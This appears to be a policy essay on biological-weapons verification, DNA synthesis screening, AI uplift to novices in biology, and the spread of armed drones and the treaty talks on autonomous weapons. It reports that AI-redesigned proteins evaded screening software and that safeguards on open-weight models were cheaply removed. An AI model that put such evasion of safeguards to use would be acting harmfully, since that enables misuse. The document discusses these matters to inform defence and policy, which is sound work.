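Nuclear material accounting works because uranium does not reproduce, but a government could destroy its stock of microbes before inspectors arrive and grow another from a sample too small for anyone to find. The size of the stock on the day of an inspection is therefore a poor guide to how much a laboratory could have a few weeks later. Equipment is no better as evidence, because vaccine plants and breweries use the same kinds of tanks and incubators as a weapons programme.

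DNA synthesis adds a further difficulty because it works from genetic sequences, and customs officers cannot stop those already in public databases. Governments have long guarded collections of dangerous microbes, and this seems to have helped against Aum, which probably never obtained a dangerous strain of anthrax. But JCVI, an American genetics institute, explained in a report on synthetic biology that a terrorist might be able to build a virus from its published sequence without a sample.

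Scientists showed early on that viruses could be made from synthetic DNA. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the subject back to 2002, when researchers chemically synthesised poliovirus. In 2017 Canadian researchers revealed that they had used mail-order DNA to rebuild horsepox, an apparently extinct relative of smallpox. The work cost about $100,000 and took roughly half a year, and the paper describing it had three authors. Producing plutonium for a bomb would cost thousands of times as much in today's money, according to estimates from the Nth Country Experiment.

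Many people concluded that someone could do the same with smallpox, which the world eradicated by 1980. The comparison with plutonium makes the horsepox synthesis sound easier than it was. David Evans, who led the work at the University of Alberta, had studied poxviruses for decades, and his team worked in a university's laboratories. The $100,000 did not include the cost of that experience. Synthesis removed the need for a sample of the virus, but the work still required tacit knowledge.

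### The talks in Geneva

The Convention's members have been trying since 2022 to agree on improvements through a working group they set up that year. Its seven topics include compliance and verification, scientific developments, and help for countries that suffer an attack. According to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, delegates at the group's August 2026 session made the most progress on a mechanism for following new science. They worked out parts of how it would report to members each year and to their review conferences.

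The Convention's members remained far apart on transfers of materials and technology. Some states want easier access to biological materials and expertise for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep their right to refuse exports that might help a weapons programme. This dispute resembles the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it gives the members who want access a reason to withhold agreement on everything else. Because the Convention's members decide by consensus, a few governments can block measures that the rest support.

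The August session left five negotiating days before a December 2026 deadline. By then the draft report was changing almost daily. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), a report from the meeting room, records that delegates received a sixth revision on the last morning and a seventh the following week. The group's recommendations go to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027, which decides what to adopt. Even a good result there would probably mean better advice and more help for poorer members, with an inspectorate still years away.

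President Trump suggested a faster route in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Moscow welcomed the idea at once despite the war in Ukraine, according to the American foreign-policy magazine Responsible Statecraft. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, published on the arms-control website The Trench, notes that the speech seemed to reverse more than two decades of American opposition to verification, but its title suggests that the proposal lacked substance. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, advises the Convention's members to worry less about the details and use the political opening.

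Fluegel's advice makes sense as diplomacy, since a US president had not offered anything similar for a long time, but whether AI verification could work depends on the details. AI could help analysts search satellite images, trade records and scientific papers for signs of a hidden programme. If a system monitored 10,000 laboratories, five of which were breaking the ban, and flagged 90% of the guilty and 1% of the innocent, it would flag four or five guilty laboratories and about 100 innocent ones. Inspectors would then have to visit them all to find out which were which, and the Convention has no inspectors. AI could help inspectors decide where to look, but it could not replace them. It would also have trouble detecting a small actor who publishes nothing and buys little.

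### Companies as a checkpoint

Someone who wants to turn a sequence into a physical virus has to get the DNA made. Most laboratories order theirs from specialist companies, so those companies are well placed to notice a dangerous request. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, call synthesis the key chokepoint for intercepting misuse, because it is where a digital sequence becomes physical material.

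A careful supplier checks that the customer and their institution exist and have a plausible need for the order. It also compares the requested sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous microbes or toxins. If the software finds a match, an employee investigates and may ask the customer for more information. Most matches are innocent, since scientists study dangerous microbes to treat the diseases they cause. The supplier then ships or refuses the order, and may report the customer to the authorities. Official American guidance, described in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, also recommends that everyone involved keep records when such sequences are transferred.

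DNA synthesis companies began screening orders in the late 2000s, mostly on their own initiative. In 2006 someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier without proper vetting, and scientists had rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus from synthetic DNA not long before. Leading firms formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to agree on common standards, partly so that a customer refused by one firm could not go to another. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and did not update it for more than a decade.

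A voluntary system is weak because careful firms bear costs that others avoid. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, point out that a firm with little or no screening can offer lower prices and faster delivery. They report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify. This figure understates coverage because it counts companies instead of orders. Mehta and Hopkins write that the major suppliers were commonly screening by 2024 and that the gaps were mostly among smaller ones. Some firms may also screen without advertising it, but the remaining gaps still matter because someone trying to avoid screening needs only one lax supplier.

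Even firms that screen orders can miss dangerous ones. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a made-up organisation with no laboratory ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza genome. Of the 38 suppliers approached, 36 shipped them, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the industry consortium. The result is worrying because it concerns a well-known virus and the industry's most careful companies. It does not show that the buyer could have used the DNA, but screening is meant to stop such orders whether or not the buyer could.

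Sentinel Bio, which funds pandemic prevention, has proposed targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. It also wants companies and governments to limit what they disclose so that a would-be attacker cannot easily tell which suppliers are lax.

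As a rough illustration of what these targets could achieve, suppose that 80% of suppliers screen orders and that 90% of those recognise a dangerous one. Then 72% of suppliers would stop the order and 28% would ship it. A person who tried three suppliers at random would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that shipped, but also a 98% chance that at least one noticed. If suppliers only refuse such orders, screening merely delays a persistent buyer, but if they also report them to police who follow up, the same level of screening makes trying several suppliers very risky. Reporting may therefore help more than another few percentage points of accuracy. The example assumes that suppliers detect dangerous orders independently of one another, which is optimistic when many of them use similar software.

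### Proteins redesigned by AI

Screening software mostly checks how closely an ordered DNA sequence resembles those of known threats. But a protein's function depends largely on its shape, and quite different sequences can fold into similar shapes. AI protein-design software, which biologists use to make better enzymes and medicines, is good at finding such alternatives.

In October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues published a study in *Science* that tested whether AI-redesigned versions of proteins of concern could get past the screening software that DNA suppliers use. Hindustan Times reports that some did. The researchers ran the tests entirely on computers and did not show that any of the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. Screening companies released fixes before the study appeared, much as software firms repair a security flaw before its discoverer makes it public.

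The repair was incomplete. Zakaria and colleagues describe later tests in which the updated programs screened fragments of AI-redesigned sequences. Some programs did better than others, and recognising fragments remained a significant problem. Newer approaches that judge a customer's orders together are at an early stage. A list of banned sequences will probably never be finished now that software can keep producing variants, so somebody has to pay for updates and check that suppliers install them.

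Redesigned proteins are a less immediate route to a weapon for a small actor than this might suggest. A computer's prediction that a new protein will work can be wrong, and testing it takes the kind of laboratory work that Aum failed at. The redesigns are more useful to someone who already has a good laboratory, and a state with one might not need to order its DNA from a commercial supplier.

AI can also design whole viral genomes, as well as single proteins. In August 2026 *Science* published work by Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, in which AI models proposed such genomes. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that 16 of the designs became viruses that infected and killed the bacterium *E. coli*. These viruses cannot infect people, and doctors may eventually use them against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The result is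 still a step beyond the drug-discovery model of 2022, whose predicted poisons nobody made, because the researchers built these designs and some of them worked. Moving from a virus that infects bacteria to one that spreads among people would be a much larger step.

### The American rules of November 2026

American policy had already begun to move from advice to conditions on funding. In 2024 the Biden administration told institutions with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. The plan, set out in *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, was for suppliers to check sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA) at first, and later those of at least 50. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace this framework within 90 days, but they took about 15 months longer than that.

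The United States issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* gives the main terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

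Lowering the length threshold for screening DNA orders involves a trade-off. Scientists routinely join short pieces of DNA into longer ones, so a rule that covered only long orders would miss many orders of concern. But short sequences from a dangerous microbe are more likely to occur in its harmless relatives too, so screening them produces more false alarms. Staff with too many false alarms to clear may check each one less carefully. How well the lower threshold works will depend largely on which sequences NIST decides to count as dangerous.

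NSTM-6 also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. These could eventually weaken commercial screening, much as 3D printers might weaken export controls on centrifuge parts, because a buyer with a machine no longer has to order DNA from a supplier. The 2024 framework covered the sale of such machines. The new policy requires the machines to block any job that verified screening software has not approved, with limited exceptions for offline use.

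NTI considers enforcement much stronger than under the earlier framework, in which suppliers largely vouched for themselves. NIST will now test both the software and the suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders through. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules may lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one scientist's violation can count against the whole university. The False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, also applies. Universities therefore have a strong reason to control their own purchasing.

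But these penalties work only on people who want federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A lone attacker would not apply for a grant, so NSTM-6 can affect one only indirectly, if suppliers that self-certify to sell to universities decide to screen all their customers. NTI notes that nothing requires them to, and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The strictest requirements therefore fall on the buyers least likely to be dangerous, though better software and testing should benefit any supplier that uses them. Another administration could also rewrite the policy, and NIST's role depends on funding from Congress.

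Congress could close the gap by regulating every supplier. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, which Mehta and Hopkins describe as the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027. The combined law would apply to every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines in the American market, and would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules. Several large suppliers support this, probably because it would also bind their cheaper competitors. Researchers, security experts and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening in June, in an open letter reported in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

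Rules elsewhere are at various stages. The table draws on Mehta and Hopkins.

| Place | Measure | Duty to screen | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Biotech Act | All firms that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of global yearly revenue | Proposed December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Suppliers | Stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms |
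| United Kingdom | Screening guidance | None, since the guidance is voluntary | Published October 2024 |
| China and India | No national policy | None | Large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the industry consortium |

BGI's membership suggests that screening depends less on good relations between governments than treaties do. A Chinese company that wants American customers has a commercial reason to meet American standards, even when relations between the two governments are poor. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that buyers in the United States account for 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and that domestic rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders. Sharing reports about suspicious customers across borders is harder, and mistrust between the American and Chinese governments adds to the difficulty. Without such sharing, a buyer whom an American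 firm has refused and reported could order from a firm in another country that doesn't know about the refusal.

### How much AI helps a novice

Screening DNA orders would matter less if almost nobody could use the DNA they bought. So far, most people have lacked the tacit knowledge to use it, and the dispute about AI in biology is largely about whether chatbots can supply that knowledge. Computer-based tests suggest that they can supply a lot of it. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

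In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues found that novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as novices who had only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks for which expert scores existed. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting all the help the models could provide. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. However, the study measured only answers to questions, not the ability to do laboratory work such as keeping a cell culture alive.

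In summer 2025, Hong and colleagues worked with the research organisation Active Site to run the best-known trial in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either AI models or the internet alone. The participants had eight weeks for a set of tasks that resembled parts of the work of producing a virus from genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the internet-only group.

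These numbers are too small to settle much. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result, and concludes with some confidence only that the models did not have a large effect. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Supporters of the tacit-knowledge view still took the result as confirmation, while others replied that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough yet.

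The second group gets some support from a later study of the participants' conversations with the models, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting work at the bench. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, of whom only 12 went on to succeed, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones. From the laboratory notebooks, Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had begun the hands-on step with choices that could have worked. The success rate among those who had a chance was therefore as high as 41%, instead of 21%.

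So part of the failure came from bad advice on a problem that a computer could have solved. The models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they handle badly worded questions better. Rodriguez and colleagues infer that a new trial could find more uplift, which seems likely. The size of the increase is hard to estimate because the 29 participants who chose correctly may also have been the most capable in the group. More than half of those 29 still failed at the lab work. The trial also gave participants the DNA they asked for from a prepared set, so it did not test whether a novice could have got dangerous material past a supplier.

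The safety reports that AI developers publish with new models also suggest that the risk is growing. They contain some evidence that the best models can improve laboratory protocols and help diagnose failed experiments. Novices appear to gain the most relative to where they start, but people who already have some biological training probably get furthest. Biosecurity specialists are right to worry about this second group, which is much smaller than the general public but already has part of the tacit knowledge that the novices in the trial lacked. No published trial of comparable size has tested how much AI helps people with this training.

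Developers' safeguards will not hold everywhere. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that her team found it cheap and "pretty trivial" to remove the safeguards from capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. She stresses that getting information from a model is one small step towards an attack, and that the remaining steps have their own barriers. RAND proposes defences at several of these steps, including DNA screening, early detection of misuse, and a response quick enough to deter an attacker. Britain has taken up part of this agenda with an AI Biosecurity Lab, which Hindustan Times says will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

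Automated laboratories could weaken the barrier of manual skill in a way that better advice cannot. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and had it test more than 36,000 mixtures for producing a standard protein. Over six rounds of experiments, the cost of the ingredients fell from $698 to $422 per gram of protein, although people still had to keep the laboratory running. As with automated chemistry, the company that runs such a laboratory could check customers and their orders before starting work. NSTM-6 applies this idea to benchtop synthesisers by making the machine wait for approval, but no comparable American rule yet requires automated laboratories to check their customers' requests.

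## Armed drones and the talks on autonomous weapons

Small groups still find pathogens and nerve agents hard to make, so the danger of wide access to them is largely a forecast, but armed drones have already spread. In about 25 years they went from a weapon that three governments used to one that insurgents and drug cartels assemble from consumer goods. Governments are now arguing in Geneva about drones that choose their own targets.

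### From three air forces to armed groups

The United States first fired missiles from a drone in combat in Afghanistan in 2001, and for most of the next decade Israel and Britain were the only other confirmed users. These drones were large aircraft that needed airfields, satellite links and trained crews. China and Turkey later sold cheaper models to dozens of governments.

Most armed groups started with much smaller drones. Islamic State bought quadcopters made for hobbyists and photographers, and used them to scout, to guide suicide drivers and to drop explosives about the size of a grenade. In October 2016 one of its booby-trapped drones killed two Kurdish fighters near Mosul. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US special operations forces, later described a day in the battle for the city when about 70 drones were in the air and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped. Iraqi forces still retook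 Mosul. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer market, changed its software in 2017 to block flights over parts of Iraq and Syria, but users could bypass the restriction or buy another brand.

The Houthis, who control much of Yemen including the capital, have gone furthest with armed drones. In July 2024 one of their drones flew more than 2,000 km and killed a man in Tel Aviv. From November 2023 they attacked over 100 merchant ships in and around the Red Sea with drones, missiles and explosive boats, and sank four. They also claimed the 2019 strike that briefly halved Saudi oil production, though the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran. The Houthis are a poor guide to what a small group can do without a state's help, because Iran supplies many of their designs and parts and they tax and govern millions of people.

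Groups with less backing have mostly copied Islamic State. In the Sahel, al-Qaeda's affiliate JNIM began dropping explosives from consumer drones in 2023, and by 2025 it was using the drones regularly in raids on army posts. Islamic State's branch in north-eastern Nigeria attacked a military base with armed drones in December 2024. Mexican cartels have used drones to bomb rivals, soldiers and villages since about 2020. In Colombia, a drone attack by a guerrilla faction brought down a police helicopter in August 2025, and 13 officers died. Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, a large paramilitary force at war with the army, have heavier drones with a much longer range. The army blamed the force for strikes in May 2025 on Port Sudan, hundreds of kilometres from the front. It also accuses the United Arab Emirates of arming the force, which the Emirates deny.

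The Institute for Economics and Peace, an Australian research group, counted 91 non-state groups that carried out at least one drone attack in 2023, up from six in 2018. A village militia that dropped one grenade counts the same as the Houthis, and Myanmar's many local resistance forces probably make up a large share of the total. Even so, the number rose fifteenfold in five years. Robin Hanson complained in 2018 that nobody had shown him a data series showing small groups becoming more dangerous. The institute's count is such a series, though it measures access to a weapon rather than the number of people killed.

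### The price of a drone and the price of stopping it

The figures below are rough public estimates, and prices vary with the buyer and the size of the order.

| Weapon | Price of one | Range | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer quadcopter | $500 to $3,000 | 10 to 20 km | up to about 1 kg |
| Shahed-136, an Iranian long-range drone | $20,000 to $50,000 | up to about 2,000 km | about 50 kg |
| MQ-9 Reaper, an American military drone | about $30 million | about 1,850 km | about 1,700 kg |
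| Interceptor drone of the kind Ukraine uses | $2,000 to $5,000 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Patriot interceptor missile | about $4 million | not applicable | not applicable |

A Patriot missile costs about $4 million, as much as about 115 Shaheds at $35,000 each. A defender should compare the cost of an interceptor with the damage it prevents, so such ratios don't prove that defence is hopeless, as people often claim. Spending $4 million to save a power station or a warship is good value. However, factories make only hundreds of these missiles a year, so a long campaign of cheap attacks can use them up. Interceptor drones, by contrast, cost less than the Shaheds they chase.

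Sending more drones also helps the attacker. If a defence stops 95% of drones, and each interception is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of ten drones gets through is 40%. For 50 drones it is 92%. The calculation is the same as the earlier one for many actors. How much this matters depends on the harm one drone can do. A consumer model can usually damage a vehicle or kill a few people.

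### The Missile Technology Control Regime

The main export control on drones, the Missile Technology Control Regime, predates concern about quadcopters. Seven Western governments set it up in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and it now has 35 members. Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it has no treaty and no inspectors.

The strictest controls cover any rocket or uncrewed aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The founders took 500 kg as the weight of a simple nuclear warhead and 300 km as the distance that would matter strategically in a small theatre of war. These systems are classed as Category I, and members of the regime start from a strong presumption against exporting them. Designers can trade payload for fuel, so officials have to work out how far an aircraft could fly with 500 kg aboard, regardless of its advertised figures.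 Category II covers many components, as well as complete systems that reach 300 km with a smaller payload. Governments decide on these exports case by case.

A consumer quadcopter has at most a fifteenth of the Category I range and about one five-hundredth of the payload. A Shahed can fly more than six times the threshold range but carries only a tenth of the threshold payload, so it falls in Category II. Iran is not a member of the regime in any case, and the regime restrains members' sales but not their purchases from non-members. Russia, a member, bought Shaheds from Iran in 2022 and then learned to build them.

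Lowering the thresholds would not help much with small drones. Their motors, batteries, cameras and radios also go into toys, farm equipment and delivery machines, and volunteers publish the flight software for free. A licensing office that tried to judge each sale would have to review millions of legitimate purchases. China is the nearest thing to a chokepoint because it supplies most of the parts, and it has required export licences for some drones and components since 2023. Beijing could tighten those rules, at a cost to its own manufacturers, but an armed group needs only a few hundred machines and can buy them from a shop in a neighbouring country.

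Range limits also matter less when someone can carry the drone most of the way to its target. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service hid 117 small drones in trucks and launched them near air bases deep inside Russia, where they damaged or destroyed bombers. The operation took a state intelligence agency about 18 months to prepare, but an armed group could easily have obtained the drones.

The regime did help to end a ballistic missile project that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq pursued in the 1980s, and large missiles remain rare outside governments. But the United States, a member, has recently weakened the regime's controls on drones. In September 2025, it announced that it would review exports of large drones such as the Reaper as it does exports of crewed aircraft, instead of treating them as missiles and presuming that exports should be refused. President Trump's first administration had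 already relaxed the rule for slower drones in 2020. American manufacturers had complained for years that Chinese, Turkish and Israeli firms were taking sales that the regime barred them from making.

Small actors had no part in that decision and will gain little from it directly, since no cartel can operate a Reaper. It could matter indirectly if other members follow and more large drones end up in countries where armies lose their arsenals. Competition between states, both commercial and strategic, explains the loosening, whereas quadcopters have spread almost entirely because of technology. A price of $1 million each would have kept hobby drones out of Mosul in 2014, but good relations between Washington, Moscow and Beijing would not have.

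### Tactical harm and what autonomy would change

Most attacks by armed groups' drones have killed a few people or none, and the worst have killed dozens. An attack on a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria, in October 2023 killed at least 89 people by the government's count, though nobody claimed responsibility. In September 2025, a strike that local rescuers blamed on the Rapid Support Forces killed more than 70 people at a mosque in the Sudanese city of El Fasher. Truck bombs, which can carry as much explosive as hundreds of quadcopters, could already kill that many people forty years ago.

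Unlike truck bombs, drones let a small group see over a hill, hit a moving vehicle and attack a guarded base without losing anyone. They have helped close airports and, together with missiles, drive shipping away from the Red Sea, which raised costs for companies on every continent. No small group has used drones to kill thousands of people in one attack, and none has beaten a functioning army with drones alone. The Syrian rebels who overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 used them well, but they also had infantry, and his army was collapsing.

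The case for expecting something worse rests on autonomy. A small attack drone now usually needs a pilot with weeks of practice and a radio link that the defender can jam. If software can recognise a target and steer towards it, the drone does not need the link in the last stretch of the flight, and if the software can also search for the target, there is little need for a pilot. Flying 200 piloted drones at once takes 200 pilots, but a handful of people might launch 200 autonomous ones. They would no longer need a large team, a requirement that Anders Sandberg considered a natural limit on small actors.

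The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued for years that small autonomous drones would be weapons of mass destruction, because the number of people killed would depend on how many drones the attacker could afford instead of how many fighters he had. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, replied that simple barriers and jamming would stop many of them, and that terrorists have rarely obtained advanced military weapons in bulk. Scharre is right that a group would still have to buy, arm, store and launch every drone. Explosives are scarce and dangerous to handle, and the police watch them closely. His argument about jamming is weaker, because jamming would do little to a drone that needs no signal.

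Autonomous weapons with error-prone software will be useful to terrorists before they are useful to armies that want to obey the law. Such armies need a system that can tell a soldier from a farmer, which is hard to build, but a group that wants to kill whoever is in a market can do without one. The recognition software can also run on a cheap onboard computer, so it is hard to restrict by controlling hardware, a problem that also affects controls on AI chips.

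It is still unclear whether anyone has used a fully autonomous weapon. UN experts reported in 2021 that drones able to attack without a data link had pursued retreating fighters in Libya, but did not establish that any drone had selected its own target. *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* (Burkhalter, 2026) reports that neither the UN nor the Red Cross could confirm in August 2026 that such weapons had ever been used. Campaigners say they have been. The disagreement is partly about evidence that outsiders cannot get, because a video of a strike looks the same whether or not a person approved it.

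### What the experts agreed in September 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The 1980 treaty, which has 128 member states, restricts arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Separate protocols cover particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can defeat a proposal by objecting. If each of the 128 members had an independent 1% chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection would be about 72%. The rule also lets members block discussion of substance before it starts. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, from a disarmament group that follows the talks, describes an annual meeting that was planned for three days but shrank to one, skipped the general debate and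 lasted 31 minutes. The advantage of the consensus rule is that it keeps the states with the most advanced weapons in the talks.

In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The experts met formally for 30 days over three years under Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador. On the last evening, 4 September 2026, he proposed that they keep working past the deadline, and they finished in the early hours of 5 September.

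The experts agreed for the first time on what a lethal autonomous weapon is. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, described it as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. According to a United Nations transcript of the final day, in den Bosch explained that the agreed wording depends on what a system can do. The experts had rejected proposals based on its designers' intentions, so a manufacturer cannot escape the definition by calling an attack drone a surveillance aircraft. He also said that soldiers choose the target if they send a weapon against a particular enemy formation they have picked out, but that if they send it to find any member of a category, such as any tank, the machine selects the target and the definition applies.

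A definition based on capability helps with verification, because a weapon with an autonomous mode counts even if its owner promises to leave the mode off. But the capability may be software that somebody can install overnight. France told a later meeting that the experts still had to work out how states should conduct legal reviews of modified systems.

In den Bosch listed the other elements of the agreed text at that meeting, which is transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text affirms that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and restates the prohibitions that follow from them. It requires human judgement and control to ensure compliance. It also calls for measures to reduce risks at different stages of a weapon's life, and for arrangements that keep people responsible for what the weapon does.

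Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes to provisions of the text that most participants supported. The final version no longer refers to the design and development of weapons. It covers only international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, while earlier drafts covered international law as a whole. It also omits earlier references to ethics and requirements that a weapon be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had argued in August that those requirements help implement the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced some of the changes at the last minute.

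Turkey, a major exporter of armed drones, joined the consensus only after stating for the record that the text created no new obligations and should not become the basis for a binding treaty. A state's agreement on those terms is little evidence of how it will behave. The definition may be more useful than the rest of the text, because later negotiators, and national governments that want to legislate sooner, can build on it.

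### "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate"

The convention's review conference, held every five years, met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. In den Bosch had said in March that the world would realistically miss that deadline, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the conference open negotiations on a set of rules. By September, 76 states had called for negotiations, including 70 of the convention's members, a 55% majority. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty, gives a higher count for halfway through the conference. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had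 backed a call for negotiations. Austria had warned that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle any of the open issues. Panama had said that if this was all the conference could offer, five days of meetings a year would be enough.

Russia took the opposite view. Its delegate told the September meeting that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI, that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that each state should decide for itself how people control such weapons. He added that autonomous weapons could bring large humanitarian advantages. That claim has some basis, since machines do not panic or seek revenge, but it would be more credible if Russia had accepted a requirement for predictability.

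The US delegate was less blunt, praising the definition and asking for a mandate of several years, with subgroups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about how states apply existing law. The delegate did not rule out an instrument, but Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the United States and Russia both opposed a binding one in November. India wanted more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technology. China said only that it supported developing rules within the convention and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone.

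The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. Members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The experts will meet again in 2027 and 2028 to work on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and will then recommend what legal form the result should take. A binding protocol remains possible but would require consensus among the members. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the lack of a negotiating mandate to Russia, while activists quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) also blame the United States.

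Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. In a working paper (ICRC, 2026), it calls for a binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot predict. It would restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, which a machine can recognise more easily than it can tell a fighter from a civilian.

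The compromise is a little better than its critics say, because the experts' task is now to produce an instrument, not just to list what one might contain. But nothing in it gives Russia or the United States a reason to change position by 2028. Both have programmes they want to protect, and the war in Ukraine has shown armies that jamming defeats remotely piloted drones. Supporters could take the matter to the General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations. But South Africa, South Korea and India oppose splitting the talks, and a treaty made there would probably lack the main producers, at least at first.

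Rivalry between states is the main reason for the deadlock. The technology has made verification harder and agreement more urgent, but the governments that blocked negotiations were thinking about one another's armies, and armed groups were hardly discussed.

### Would a ban reach armed groups?

Some supporters of a treaty do cite the risk from small actors. Anews, a Turkish news channel, reports that before the November conference the UN human rights office warned that autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations unless states prohibit them. Sceptics answer that a ban would bind only those who comply, so armies that obey the law would give up a useful weapon while cartels continued to use it.

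The sceptics overstate their legal case. In 2001 members amended the convention so that its existing protocols also apply in civil wars. In states that have accepted the amendment, the protocols bind every party to the conflict, including rebels. A new protocol could do the same, and some armed groups have kept promises about landmines. But a group that bombs markets is already breaking the most basic rule of war and is unlikely to obey another prohibition.

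The better argument for a ban is that it would reduce supply. An armed group can get an autonomous weapon from a friendly government, capture or buy one from an army's stocks, or build one from consumer parts and software. A treaty that banned production and transfer would shrink the first two sources. The convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers prohibited their use and forbade members to transfer them to any state or non-state body, but it did not ban production. It was adopted before any army had deployed them widely. No industry grew up to make them, and armed groups have not acquired them. However, people regularly dazzle airline pilots with cheap laser pointers, which the protocol does not cover.

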